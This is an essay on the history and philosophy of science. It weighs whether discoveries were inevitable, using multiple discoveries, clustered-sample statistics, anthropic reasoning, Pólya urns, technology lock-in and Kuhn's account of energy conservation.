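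Contingentists, for their part, can seldom point to an alternative science. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an imaginary alien civilisation whose science matches ours in its predictions but takes an unrecognisable form, but this scenario does not show that such a science is possible. Radick offers a more concrete candidate. After 1900, William Bateson and Raphael Weldon, English biologists who had studied together at Cambridge, drew opposite conclusions from Mendel's rediscovered paper. Bateson built the new science of genetics on it. Weldon collected peas from commercial breeders, showed that their colours ran continuously from green to yellow, and argued that the effect of any inherited factor depends on ancestry and environment. He died in 1906 with his book unfinished. Radick asks whether a biology built on Weldon's ideas could have been as successful as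 ours. It might have been, but Radick also reports that current research is moving towards Weldon's emphasis on context, which suggests that the two approaches were compatible. If so, the case does not meet Hacking's definition.

But a lack of convincing alternatives is poor evidence for inevitability. Virmajoki had earlier proposed that a feature of science is contingent to the extent that we can describe a plausible history without it. In *Forever Trusting Who We Are. Can We Escape the Present Science?* (2020), he worries that we judge plausibility by present science, so any rival to it looks implausible. This would guarantee the inevitability of existing results "through the backdoor".

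### Prerequisites that were multiples too

Believers in inevitability can fairly reply that the prerequisites may themselves have been multiples. The telephone needed the telegraph, and Cooke and Wheatstone in England and Morse in the United States each developed an electric telegraph in the 1830s. If prerequisites were generally multiples, losing one discoverer would not have removed them, and q should be close to 1.

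The reply is right that multiples further back are evidence about q. But each one shows only that a step was likely given the steps before it, so q is the product of these chances. If a discovery needs ten earlier steps, and each has a 95% chance once the previous ones are in place, the chance of all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

A 95% chance per step is generous, because it assumes that each step would attract three discoverers on average (a μ of 3). With a μ of 2, the chance for the whole chain falls to 23%, and with a μ of 1 it falls to 1%. At Clancy's illustrative rate for important ideas, each step has an 88% chance of being discovered within twenty years, and the chance that all ten steps succeed is 27%.

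Some of these failures are delays, because a missed step may still come later. If each step gets forty years instead of twenty, the 27% rises to 86%, although the last step could then come centuries late. The reply therefore supports the claim that something would have been discovered eventually much better than the claim that it would have been discovered at about the time it was.

Some prerequisites, such as the demand and patent law behind the telephone, are not discoveries, so lists of multiples don't show how likely they were. No one has a complete list of what a discovery needed, either. The blog The Roots of Progress collects inventions that seem to have arrived much later than they could have, such as the cotton gin and the bicycle. Either few people tried to make them, or they depended on something historians have overlooked. In the second case, multiplying the probabilities of the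 known steps overstates q.

### What decides between 60% and 84%

The chain calculation assumes that every step is necessary, but often there is more than one way to reach a result. If a discovery has two independent routes, each with a 60% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.4^2, or 84%. With three it is 94%. The forum post *What makes a scientific fact ripe for discovery* argues that problems open to several approaches are riper for this reason. It adds that well-understood results usually have several good solutions, just as many theorems have several proofs.

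The chance of success depends on where the routes separate. Two complete chains of ten steps, each step at 95%, give the 84% just calculated. If every step can instead be made in two independent ways, each at 95%, a step fails only once in 400 times, and the whole chain succeeds 97.5% of the time. Merton thought the rise of modern science had such alternatives at an early step. By Bouterse's account, he held that Puritan ethics and hopes of economic and military benefit had helped science become established, but that other conditions could have done the same. Other steps have no substitute. A laboratory population of bacteria, for example, could evolve a new ability only after a particular earlier mutation.

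When failures tend to occur together, a chain of required steps is more likely to succeed, but a set of alternative routes is less likely to. If all ten steps fail in the same 5% of histories, perhaps those in which nobody pays for science, the chain has a 95% chance, and multiplying the steps' separate chances gave too low a figure. If two 60% routes always succeed or fail together, having both is no better than having one. In an intermediate case, both routes might need a common element that has a 75% chance of existing, and each might then have an independent 80% chance of working. Each route still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.75 × 0.96, or 72%.

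Darwin and Wallace shared an influence in Malthus, or in the climate of thought that Young described, just as competing AI laboratories share chips and data. A separate route to natural selection would have to avoid that influence. Bowler thinks that without Darwin the theory would have emerged later in the nineteenth century, when the eugenics movement drew attention to heredity in human society. But that movement had sources in the same Victorian culture, so treating this route as independent of Darwin and Wallace's would take further argument.

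The number of steps still uncertain depends on the date of the change. Bouterse's chapter *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* mentions the extreme case, in which civilisation never leaves the Bronze Age and modern science never begins. If the change comes after seven of the ten steps are complete, the chance of completing the other three is 0.95^3, or 86%, instead of 60% for all ten. After nine steps, it is 95%.

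Most thought experiments about a discoverer's death set it at a late date. If Darwin had drowned on the *Beagle* in the 1830s, Malthus's essay would already have been in print for more than thirty years, and Wallace could still have read it. This scenario therefore takes the essay for granted, however likely or unlikely it was in the 1790s. A change in the 1780s, when Malthus was a young man, could have left both Darwin and Wallace without the essay, and their two papers of 1858 don't show how many naturalists would then have reached natural selection another way.

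## Hundreds of cases, but only one history

The case of Darwin and Wallace cannot show how likely Malthus was to write his essay, but it is only one of hundreds. Someone who believes in inevitability may hope that the cases are stronger evidence together. Any single discovery might have depended on a fluke, but it would be strange if all 264 on Merton's list had. Similarly, a pollster learns almost nothing from one voter but a great deal from a thousand.

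The pollster's method works only if the voters are more or less independent of one another. If all of them live in the same village, a thousand interviews may reveal little about the country, because neighbours tend to vote alike. Statisticians call this a clustered sample, and they can calculate what it is worth. Let σ² be the variance of a single case and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two cases, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The average of n cases then has the variance

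σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent cases has the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

so n clustered cases are worth only m independent ones.

Here each case is a discovery, and we want to know whether people would also have made it in histories that differ from ours in some stated way. The correlation measures how strongly histories that lack one discovery tend to lack the others too. The table shows how many independent cases each list is equivalent to.

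| List | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Thomas, 148 cases | 60 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Merton, 264 cases | 73 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| Simonton, 1,434 cases | 94 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the cases on a list have correlation ρ with one another, the list can never provide more evidence than 1/ρ independent cases. If ρ is 0.1, Simonton's decade of searching by hand added the equivalent of half an independent case to what Ogburn and Thomas already had.

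The correlation depends on what change to history we imagine. If Bell had died in 1875, it would not have affected the discovery of Neptune in 1846 or the work of chemists. For changes as small as one person's death, ρ is close to 0 and hundreds of cases count as hundreds, so multiples are good evidence of redundancy. But a Europe without printing, or without anyone to pay for research, would have lost many discoveries together.

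Merton's own explanation of multiples implies a high correlation for changes of this larger kind. In 1963 he wrote that scientists far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". One such force was the need to find a ship's longitude. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes Merton's account of how this problem focused the efforts of seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton in his work on the motion of the moon. Without long sea voyages, all of that work would have lost the same motive. The more that shared forces explain why discoveries come in pairs, the fewer independent observations the pairs provide.

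### Why the correlation stays hidden

We can't estimate ρ, the correlation between discoveries, from the historical record, because all the cases come from one history. In one possible scenario, each of 264 discoveries has an independent 90% chance of being made. In another, half of all possible histories never develop organised science and make none of the discoveries, while the other half make each one with a 90% chance. In the first scenario, the correlation is 0 and a typical discovery has a 90% chance overall. In the second, the correlation is about 0.8 and the overall chance is 45%.

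If a historian in a society with organised science had written down the 264 discoveries in advance, about 238 of them would be made in either case, with the same scatter of failures. The historian's only clue would be that organised science arose at all. That was certain in the first case and an even chance in the second, so it favours the first by two to one. The ratio would be the same if the list had 26,400 entries.

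A believer in inevitability can answer that our history contains many partly separate histories. Simonton's multiples run from 1350 to 1990 and cover many sciences. The ruin of a patron in Renaissance Italy would hardly have affected German chemistry in the 1860s, or at least not in any way we can trace. If Merton's 264 cases fell into twelve groups of 22, each covering one field in one century, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, they would be worth about 23 independent cases. They would be worth about two if the correlation were 0.5 throughout.

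This is a fair reply, but a remaining correlation of only 0.1 between the groups would cut the 23 to 7. Some correlation surely remains, since later fields used the results of earlier ones, as nineteenth-century physics used seventeenth-century calculus. The reply works well for disturbances that stay local. It doesn't help much with early changes that would have spread through a whole civilisation, which are the ones at issue when people say that history would have turned out the same.

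### How discoveries get onto a list

Historians compile lists of discoveries afterwards, so the lists contain only what somebody found and later scientists thought worth remembering. Merton notes in passing that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently. These shared errors hardly ever appear on the lists, which makes independent agreement look like a better guide to the truth than it is.

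The length of the lists raises a similar problem. If scientists had missed half of our discoveries and made many others instead, they would still have worked in crowded fields, and rivals would still have made the same discovery in the same year. Historians could still have compiled 264 multiples, and some would probably have concluded that science was bound to develop as it did.

Publication ends the search for a discovery, so a singleton looks the same whether the next person was a month or a century behind. Merton held that singletons are, in Brooke's phrase, "merely forestalled multiples". This could be true of nearly all singletons or of one in ten, and the published record would look much the same. Merton cited anxiety about priority in support, but that anxiety comes mostly from people who could see a rival coming, so it is weak evidence about fields where nobody had reason to worry.

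Wikipedia has a long list of multiple discoveries. In 2024 contributors to an online forum tried to list discoveries that nobody else was close to making, because they thought a researcher who wants to make a difference would do better to study people who had no competition. The nominations included Claude Shannon's information theory, Georg Cantor's set theory and Charles Goodyear's vulcanised rubber.

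Several nominations were questionable. One contributor proposed Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability based on new evidence, which was published in 1763, after Thomas Bayes had died. But Pierre-Simon Laplace worked it out independently from 1774. Two contributors disagreed about general relativity. One had struck it from a list of candidates because it had more than one discoverer. The other thought it was far ahead of its time, because the only people who came close, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were arguably following Einstein's own work. Their disagreement was about what counts as independent, so searching for more co-discoverers would not settle it. Einstein thought that special relativity, his earlier theory, had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

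One of the contributors pointed out that a singleton is hard to verify unless people neglected it for a long time. Neglect removes the effect of publication, so we can see how long others took to find the same thing. Cavendish's unpublished results are one such case, and they support Merton. The geneticist Barbara McClintock's work is a less clear case. In the 1940s she concluded from crosses of maize plants that some genetic elements move around on the chromosomes. Most of her colleagues dismissed the idea, and molecular biologists confirmed it only in the 1960s and 1970s.

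Even these cases are biased towards Merton's claim. We hear of a neglected discovery because somebody later made it again, or understood enough to recognise it in the old papers. A result that lies in an unread notebook and that nobody has found since would be the clearest exception to the claim, but historians can't count it because they don't know it exists.

### Mendel's thirty-four years

Mendel is the most famous neglected discoverer. His paper on peas appeared in 1866, but so few people noticed it before 1900 that it did very little to stop others from looking for the same laws of heredity.

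Nobody else published Mendel's laws for 34 years after he did in 1866. If the chance of rediscovery were 10% a year, Clancy's illustrative figure for important ideas, the probability of a gap that long would be 0.9^34, or about 3%. At 2% a year, the figure for an ordinary result, it would be 50%. The gap suggests that for most of the period the yearly chance was well below what we would expect for such an important result. It must have been far higher by 1900, when three people found the laws within weeks of each other. But this is one gap, and people cite Mendel because his wait was so long, so we should not read too much into it.

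Kroeber took the rediscovery of Mendel's work by de Vries, Correns and Tschermak as proof that genetics was due in 1900. That requires the three to have worked independently of one another and of Mendel. Kinzel's *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical dispute over contingency in science, gives Radick's reasons for doubting that they did. They had influences in common, and all of them had known of Mendel's work earlier in their research. Their "Mendelian" principles also only partly resembled his conclusions. If knowing of Mendel helped them, his paper was one of the prerequisites for its own rediscovery, and the events of 1900 are weak evidence of what would have happened without his work.

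### Evolution's single run

Biologists face the problem of the single history in a purer form, because human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of, on the only planet we can examine. This made the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers hopeful about artificial intelligence. Both argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so too, and before very long.

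Their argument assumes that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, ask how we could know that. They compare one hypothesis, in which a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence and most planets with life get there, with another, in which getting there takes so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. Under either hypothesis, everyone who evolved and can ask the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. So it seems we can't tell which hypothesis is true from our existence alone.

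Whether our one history can show how likely it was depends on a disputed point about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a case where God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That favours tails by a hundred to one before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

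Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we can't infer how difficult the steps to human intelligence were from the fact that they happened on Earth, because observers will always find that their ancestors took those steps. We can learn more from features that observers don't need, such as echolocation. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth would make the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure.

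The same distinction applies to the history of science. Historians of science could not exist without science, so on this assumption the two-to-one clue in the earlier example, that organised science arose at all, is worthless. The telephone is more like echolocation, because historians could have existed without it. Its invention would be evidence that it was likely to be invented, provided someone had named it in advance.

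The Self-Indication Assumption gives the opposite result, favouring the smooth path by a factor of about 10^1000 because far more observers like us would exist on that path. If we accepted the assumption, we could argue in the same way that histories like ours are common. But that conclusion would rest on almost no evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the assumption has other consequences that are hard to accept. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that such a world exists.

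Biology has multiples too, known as convergent evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from our own line. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that these abilities were not exceedingly hard to evolve once there were nervous systems. But nervous systems evolved only once, and the common ancestor already had one, so luck at that step would have benefited every later lineage. Eyes also evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. These cases share an ancestor, much as Darwin and Wallace shared the influence of Malthus.

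Human intelligence may be a forestalled multiple in Merton's sense. Our species caused mass extinctions, including those of all the other hominids, and became the dominant toolmaker. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find no comparable species on their own planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

A single successful run also shows how long each step took, but these times are easy to misread. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people picking five locks by trial and error, with average times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Each person has one hour to open all five, and we hear only from those who succeed. In the successful attempts, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, and even a lock that needs a million years on average would take about as long. So if a history has to succeed before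 anyone can study it, a step that took thirty years may usually take that long, or it may usually take thousands of years and have happened to go quickly.

The time left over at the end is more useful. If a successful run must complete n hard steps within a fixed period, the chance that it finishes them in the first fraction f of that period is f^n. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would have finished that early, but with a hundred steps only about one in five billion would have. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think we can rule out hundreds of hard steps but not a handful. Historians cannot easily use this calculation, because nobody knows of a deadline by which a civilisation must develop science.

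### Imagined histories

Historians who imagine alternative histories of science mostly end up close to the science we have. Inevitability would explain this, but in 2020 Luca Tambolo, one of the two philosophers who rejected the inference from multiples, gave a different explanation. An author whose imagined chemists succeed with a theory we think false will tend to steer them back, step by step, towards the theory we accept. Virmajoki's worry about judging plausibility by present science arose from this explanation.

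Political events are much less repeatable than scientific discoveries. Virmajoki compares two changes to history. If Hitler had never come to power, there would have been no war in 1939, and any later war would have been a different one, with differently prepared armies. If Robert Millikan had not measured the charge of the electron, someone else could have measured it later on identical electrons.

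This seems to me the best argument that scientific results are less contingent than wars, but it holds only if the later physicists would have used adequate methods. Felix Ehrenhaft, a contemporary of Millikan, obtained a different value for the charge from a different experiment. If he had been the only one working on the problem, physicists might have eventually corrected him, or they might have judged other experiments by his value. We can't find out which by imagining that history, because we already know that Millikan was right.

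### The demand for an alternative science

Inevitabilists, who hold that any successful inquiry into the same subject would reach our results, challenge anyone who thinks science could have turned out differently to show them a different science that works as well as ours. Hacking called this demand "put up or shut up". Kinzel goes through the ways contingentists might respond and concludes that none of them would persuade a determined opponent.

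One response is to revive a theory that lost. The philosopher Hasok Chang has done this for phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off, and Radick has done it for Weldon's biology. Steven French objects that such alternatives face a dilemma. If the lost theory was only a sketch, nobody can say whether it would have grown into a successful science. If it was fully worked out, it was an actual theory that scientists abandoned, presumably for good reasons.

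Quantum mechanics offers a better candidate. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a version that gives the same predictions as the standard one, but in which every particle always has a definite position and moves deterministically. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* recounts James Cushing's case that physicists could have developed it in the 1920s with the theoretical resources they already had. They would then have had to choose between two theories that no experiment could separate, and the nearly classical one might well have seemed more natural. French's dilemma has less force here, since Bohm's theory is complete and the standard version was already dominant when it appeared. But because Bohm's theory uses the same formalism, the case shows only that our picture of what the equations mean could have been different, not that the equations could have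 been.

The philosopher Léna Soler imagines two communities that have studied the same physical world separately for a long time, with equal success. If their theories conflicted, an inevitabilist could say that the physicists had not yet found the way to reconcile them. If the theories merged, a contingentist could say that the physicists had altered both to make them fit. Soler thinks people must choose a side before they can say what either result means.

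Soler also rejects the demand itself. *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* (Aylward, 2019) reports her observation that people treat inevitabilism as the natural starting point and leave contingentists to prove their case, although inevitabilists have seldom argued for this advantage. Others add that the demand is unfair because building a rival science would take whole communities of researchers and decades of funding, all of which have gone to the science we have. Kinzel accepts this defence but thinks it creates a problem. If an alternative science would need an entirely different history, evidence from our own history hardly bears on whether that science was possible.

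Inevitabilists have a similar problem. Ole Rømer's seventeenth-century observations led to a figure of about 140,000 miles per second for the speed of light, which is about 186,000. This counts against the claim that any serious investigator would have found the correct value. If inevitabilists reply that Rømer would have found it with modern instruments and no mistakes, they are claiming only that people who investigate as we did will get our results. According to Kidd (2015), an inevitabilist has to establish both that any rigorous and properly funded investigation would have reached the result and that we can have good enough grounds for saying so. The second is very hard to establish because we have only one history to examine.

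The stalemate is less complete than Kinzel and Soler suggest. No observation would force a determined opponent to give in, but that is true of most disputes in history. If contingency is a matter of degree, evidence can make a result look more or less contingent without settling the question. Kinzel quotes a test of this sort from Radick, in which the inevitability of a conclusion becomes more plausible as more trajectories converge on it and as those trajectories are more independent. In the formula for clustered samples, n is the number of trajectories and ρ measures how much they depend on one another. Multiples provide many trajectories, but not very independent ones, so better evidence would have to come from societies or experimental runs that really were separate.

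Aylward thinks it is fairer to judge each field or theory separately, with neither side as the default, because the results of science are too varied for one answer to fit them all. I find this persuasive, and it counts against pooling, since an average over mathematics, chemistry and telegraph equipment may be wrong for each of them. But judging fields separately also leaves smaller samples of more similar cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 22 multiples from one field in one century provide about as much evidence as two independent cases.

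## How the answer changes with how precisely the outcome is described

Judging each field separately still requires deciding what counts as the same result. Li and colleagues imagine a world in which Franklin's account of DNA had prevailed over Watson and Crick's, and Church's account of computation over Turing's. Science, they write, "would still have advanced". That is surely true, but it would be true of almost any history with working scientists. The more specific claim that the imagined world would also have had Turing's machines by 1937 is much more likely to be false.

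The two claims differ in grain, which is how finely we describe an outcome. A coarse outcome is a set of finer ones. "Somebody patents a working telephone in the 1870s" covers Bell in March 1876, Gray a year later, and many other possibilities. If any of these happens, the coarse outcome happens too, so it is at least as probable as each of them. When the finer outcomes exclude one another, their probabilities add up:

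P(coarse) = P(fine₁) + P(fine₂) + P(fine₃) + …

Suppose ten people each have a 9% chance of being the first to patent a telephone. There is then a 90% chance that one of them will, even though no particular person is likely to. One historian can correctly call the telephone nearly inevitable while another correctly calls Bell's telephone a fluke. For the same reason, knowledge can have both the robust trunk and the fragile twigs that Clancy describes.

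The probability of almost any event depends on how precisely we describe it. It was practically certain that people would find some way to send messages faster than a horse, but almost impossible that Bell would get his telephone to work on exactly 10 March 1876.

### An urn that always settles

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process that separates the two kinds of outcome exactly. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeat this as many times as you like.

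The first draw changes the share of red from one half to either two thirds or one third. By the thousandth draw the urn holds about a thousand balls, so one more can move the share by only a tenth of a percentage point. The changes also have no preferred direction. If the urn holds N balls and the share of red is x, then x is also the chance of adding a red ball, and the expected share after the next draw is

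(xN + x) / (N + 1) = x

The share of red settles to some value with probability 1. This follows from a theorem of probability that applies to any quantity that stays between 0 and 1 and on average neither rises nor falls.

To find where it settles, take any particular order of n draws that includes k reds. Its probability is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, and multiplying the two gives

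P(k reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1)

Every number of reds is equally likely. After 99 draws, for example, each number from 0 to 99 has a 1% chance. In the long run, the share of red is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose one run settles at 82% red. Before the run, the share was certain to settle somewhere. There was a 50% chance that one colour would end up with more than three quarters of the balls, and a 5% chance that red would end up with between 80% and 85%. The chance of exactly 82% was zero.

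Early changes also matter more than late ones. Changing the colour of the ball added at draw m changes the expected final share by 1/(m + 2), which is 33 percentage points for the first draw and about 0.1 for the thousandth. Someone who began watching after the thousandth draw would see the share barely move, even if someone changed the colour of a ball. They might easily mistake a share of 82% for a permanent feature of urns, when it came from a few early draws.

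Small changes to the rule give quite different results. If we draw three balls each time and add one of the majority colour, the urn always ends up almost entirely one colour, but it could be either. If we instead add a ball of the colour we did not draw, the share settles at one half in every run, so even a precise description of the result doesn't vary. In a single run, all three urns look equally settled.

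### How light water won

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that competing technologies often behave like the urn in which one colour takes over. He attributed this to increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, because its makers learn to build it better and more people know how to operate it.

A simple version of his model has two technologies, A and B, and customers who arrive one at a time. Each customer is equally likely to value A ten points above B or B ten points above A. Every sale of a technology adds one point to its value for all later customers. At first customers buy the technology they naturally prefer, so A's lead over B is a random walk. Once either technology is eleven sales ahead, all later customers buy it, even those who would naturally prefer the other. One technology is certain to capture the market, after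 121 sales on average, and A and B have equal chances. If a government had bought five units of A before the market opened, A's chance would have been 73%.

Arthur also thought the worse technology could win, because customers who look only at today's value ignore how good the loser might have become. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of a better technology has good reason to subsidise its early customers, and that buyers try to predict which technology will win, so bad mistakes should be rarer than Arthur's model implies. This is a strong objection to the claim that markets often choose badly, but it does much less to show that the winner was predictable when the rivals were about equally good.

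Robin Cowan applied the idea to nuclear power in 1990. Most of the world's power reactors use light water (ordinary water) to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In the 1950s light water had serious rivals. Canada was developing heavy-water reactors, and Britain and France had gas-cooled reactors with graphite. But the US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines, and when the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's programme had the most developed design. The station at Shippingport opened in 1957. American companies then sold light-water plants at home and abroad, with government help, and their lead in experience attracted more buyers. France gave up its own design in 1969. Cowan found no good evidence that light water had been the best technology.

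On this account, the dominance of some reactor design or other was much less contingent than the dominance of light water. But Cowan had only one history to work with, and the Navy's choice was not random, since a light-water reactor could be made small enough for a submarine. Light water might therefore have won in most histories in which a navy was the first big customer, and the contingent fact would then be that a navy came first. Light water's dominance was also incomplete, since Canada kept its heavy-water reactors.

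### Twelve discoverers of energy conservation

It is harder to tell whether two scientists have discovered the same thing than to tell a heavy-water reactor from a light-water one. The best-known test case is the conservation of energy, the law that energy can change form but the total never changes. In 1959 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn presented it as an example of simultaneous discovery and named twelve men who had reached at least part of the idea.

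Katzir (2019), in *Employment Before Formulation*, explains that Kuhn divided the discoverers of energy conservation into three groups. Only Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz combined a general statement with quantitative applications. Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann and Hirn dealt only with the exchange between heat and mechanical work. Mohr, Grove, Faraday and Liebig wrote about the powers of nature in general but had no quantitative concept of energy. The number of discoverers therefore depends on how we define the discovery.

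| What counts as the discovery | Who made it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An essential part of the idea | All of Kuhn's pioneers | 12 |
| A quantitative exchange between heat and work | Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz, Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann, Hirn | 8 |
| A general principle with quantitative applications | Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz | 4 |
| A general mathematical law | Helmholtz | 1 |

Price's model takes the number of discoverers as its data, so the same episode could suggest that the discovery was highly redundant or that it depended on one person, depending on who is counted. Historians have kept revising the count. Katzir reports that Kenneth Caneva denied that Colding had any concept of energy, and that Olivier Darrigol found a principle of energy conservation, though only for mechanical systems, in work by Saint-Venant from 1834. *Kuhn Revisited*, a July 2026 conference paper,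 expands the list of discoverers to twenty.

Whether Carnot belongs on the list of people who discovered energy conservation depends on whether a discovery has to be public. In his 1824 book, he compared a steam engine to a water mill. He thought heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one and that none of it disappears, just as a mill uses up no water. That contradicts energy conservation, because the engine turns some of the heat into work. But Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, note that Carnot changed his mind in manuscripts he never published.

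Bowler and Morus also ask whether one can discover a general principle the way Herschel discovered Uranus. Two astronomers can check that they are pointing at the same planet, but two physicists who state a principle can only compare their statements. The men on Kuhn's list described what they had found in different ways, and they did not use the word "energy" for the conserved quantity until rather late.

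Kuhn knew this, and Whitty quotes his remark that what we see is "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". Kuhn thought the elements of the theory had emerged quickly and in some disorder, and that others put them together shortly afterwards.

He gave three reasons why they had emerged when they did, which this report would call shared prerequisites. Experimenters had found many ways to turn one natural power into another, engineers were concerned with the efficiency of engines, and German *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic philosophy of nature, taught that all natural forces were forms of a single one. Later historians rejected the first and third. Katzir reports that physicists already knew of many conversions in the late eighteenth century, and that closer study found no link between any important contributor and *Naturphilosophie*. The concern with engines has held up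 better as an explanation, but it mattered to Joule and not to Helmholtz. *Kuhn Revisited* gives a different list, which includes the widespread acceptance that heat is a motion of molecules. The prerequisites that discoverers share depend on who counts as a discoverer, so they also change with how precisely the discovery is described.

Describing the outcome less precisely gives a longer list of discoverers, but they may be less independent of one another. Katzir finds that scientists such as Fresnel and Ampère used arguments of this kind from the late 1810s, without a general law, and that some of the later men knew of these uses. According to *Kuhn Revisited*, nearly all of the twenty either had contact with some of the others or knew their work, and Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought.

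The pioneers took different routes. Joule wanted to know how much zinc an electric motor consumed for the work it did. By 1845 he had calculated that the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit was equivalent to the work done by 890 pounds falling one foot. Mayer and Helmholtz were thinking about how animals produce heat and do work. As with Darwin and Wallace, these differences are evidence that the result did not depend on any one route. But people who start from different problems usually reach somewhat different results, so the more alike we require the results to be, the fewer routes we have left to compare.

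### Doing the same job

The economist Jacob Schmookler made this a general objection to the lists of multiples in 1966, arguing that they count different inventions of the same kind as the same invention. James Rumsey's steamboat, for example, pumped a jet of water out of its stern, while Robert Fulton's had paddle wheels. In 1978, the historian Edward Constant found similar variety among steam turbines. Gustaf de Laval's turbine drove a single wheel at very high speed, and Charles Parsons's let the steam expand gradually through many stages.

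Schmookler and Constant were right that the machines differed. But no two events are alike in every detail, so any multiple becomes a set of singletons if we describe it precisely enough. Sunrises also differ in detail, though they are inevitable, so such differences cannot show that inventions are contingent. The objection does show that anyone who cites a multiple has to say in what respect the inventions were the same.

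Two independent discoveries are usually considered the same if they were functionally equivalent, meaning that either could have done the other's work. The sociologist Merton applied the term to people when he called a genius the functional equivalent of many lesser scientists. Li and colleagues apply it to papers that build on the same idea to address similar problems. The criterion is sensible, but we still have to specify what work the discoveries were supposed to do. Church and Turing both proved that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in formal logic, and their papers are equivalent for that purpose. They were not equally persuasive to Gödel, who found Church's definition of a mechanical procedure unsatisfactory and accepted Turing's.

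Merton's paper also discusses Freud's theory of dreams. Freud held that dreams are confused because something in the mind struggles for expression and other mental forces resist it. He considered this the essential part of his theory, and said that the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus had reached it independently in a work of fiction. The two may well have had the same idea, but it is hard to believe that the story would have led to psychoanalysis without Freud.

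The number of people who discovered oxygen also depends on what counts as discovering it. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn counts at least three men with a legitimate claim, and says several other chemists must have had oxygen-rich air in their vessels in the early 1770s without knowing it. Scheele and Priestley both collected the gas. Priestley thought it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, whereas Lavoisier came to see it as a distinct component of the atmosphere. Oxygen had many discoverers if producing the gas is enough, but perhaps only one if the discoverer has to understand its part in burning.

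Whitty suggests that mathematicians can avoid much of this trouble by counting theorem by theorem, since a theorem has a definite statement. This approach helps. In the 1920s, for example, Kurt Reidemeister in Vienna, and James Alexander and Garland Briggs at Princeton, proved the same result about when two diagrams show the same knot, although the historian Moritz Epple contrasts the thinking behind the two proofs. But deciding whether two theorems are the same can still take judgement. Whitty's other examples include a theorem about flow through networks, which Ford and Fulkerson reported in 1954 and Anton Kotzig proved in a restricted version two years later. Stephen Cook's 1971 theorem, a foundation of the theory of computational difficulty, has a Soviet counterpart by Leonid Levin that Whitty calls only roughly equivalent.

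People with something at stake tend to describe an idea at whatever level of detail suits them. The Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca complained for decades that Vilfredo Pareto had taken his theory of the "political class" and renamed it the theory of the "elite". Mosca maintained that in the social sciences the concept matters, not the wording. A broad description benefits whoever was first, because it makes all the later versions copies, and a detailed one benefits latecomers. Historians who argue about inevitability are similarly tempted to choose the level of detail that supports their case.

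### Camera eyes

The debate between Gould and Conway Morris over the tape of life may have run so long partly for this reason. Measure for Measure attributes to Gould the thesis that "no important and sufficiently specific evolutionary outcomes are robustly replicable". What this thesis rules out depends largely on how specific an outcome has to be. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould discussed *Pikaia*, a small swimming Cambrian animal that he took to be an early relative of the vertebrates. He thought that if its line had died out, there would have been no vertebrates and no people.

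Conway Morris accepted that accidents happen constantly in evolution but thought they mattered little, because physics and chemistry allow only a limited number of good designs. His best-known example of a recurring design is the camera eye, in which a single lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Vertebrates and octopuses both have it, but their last common ancestor did not.

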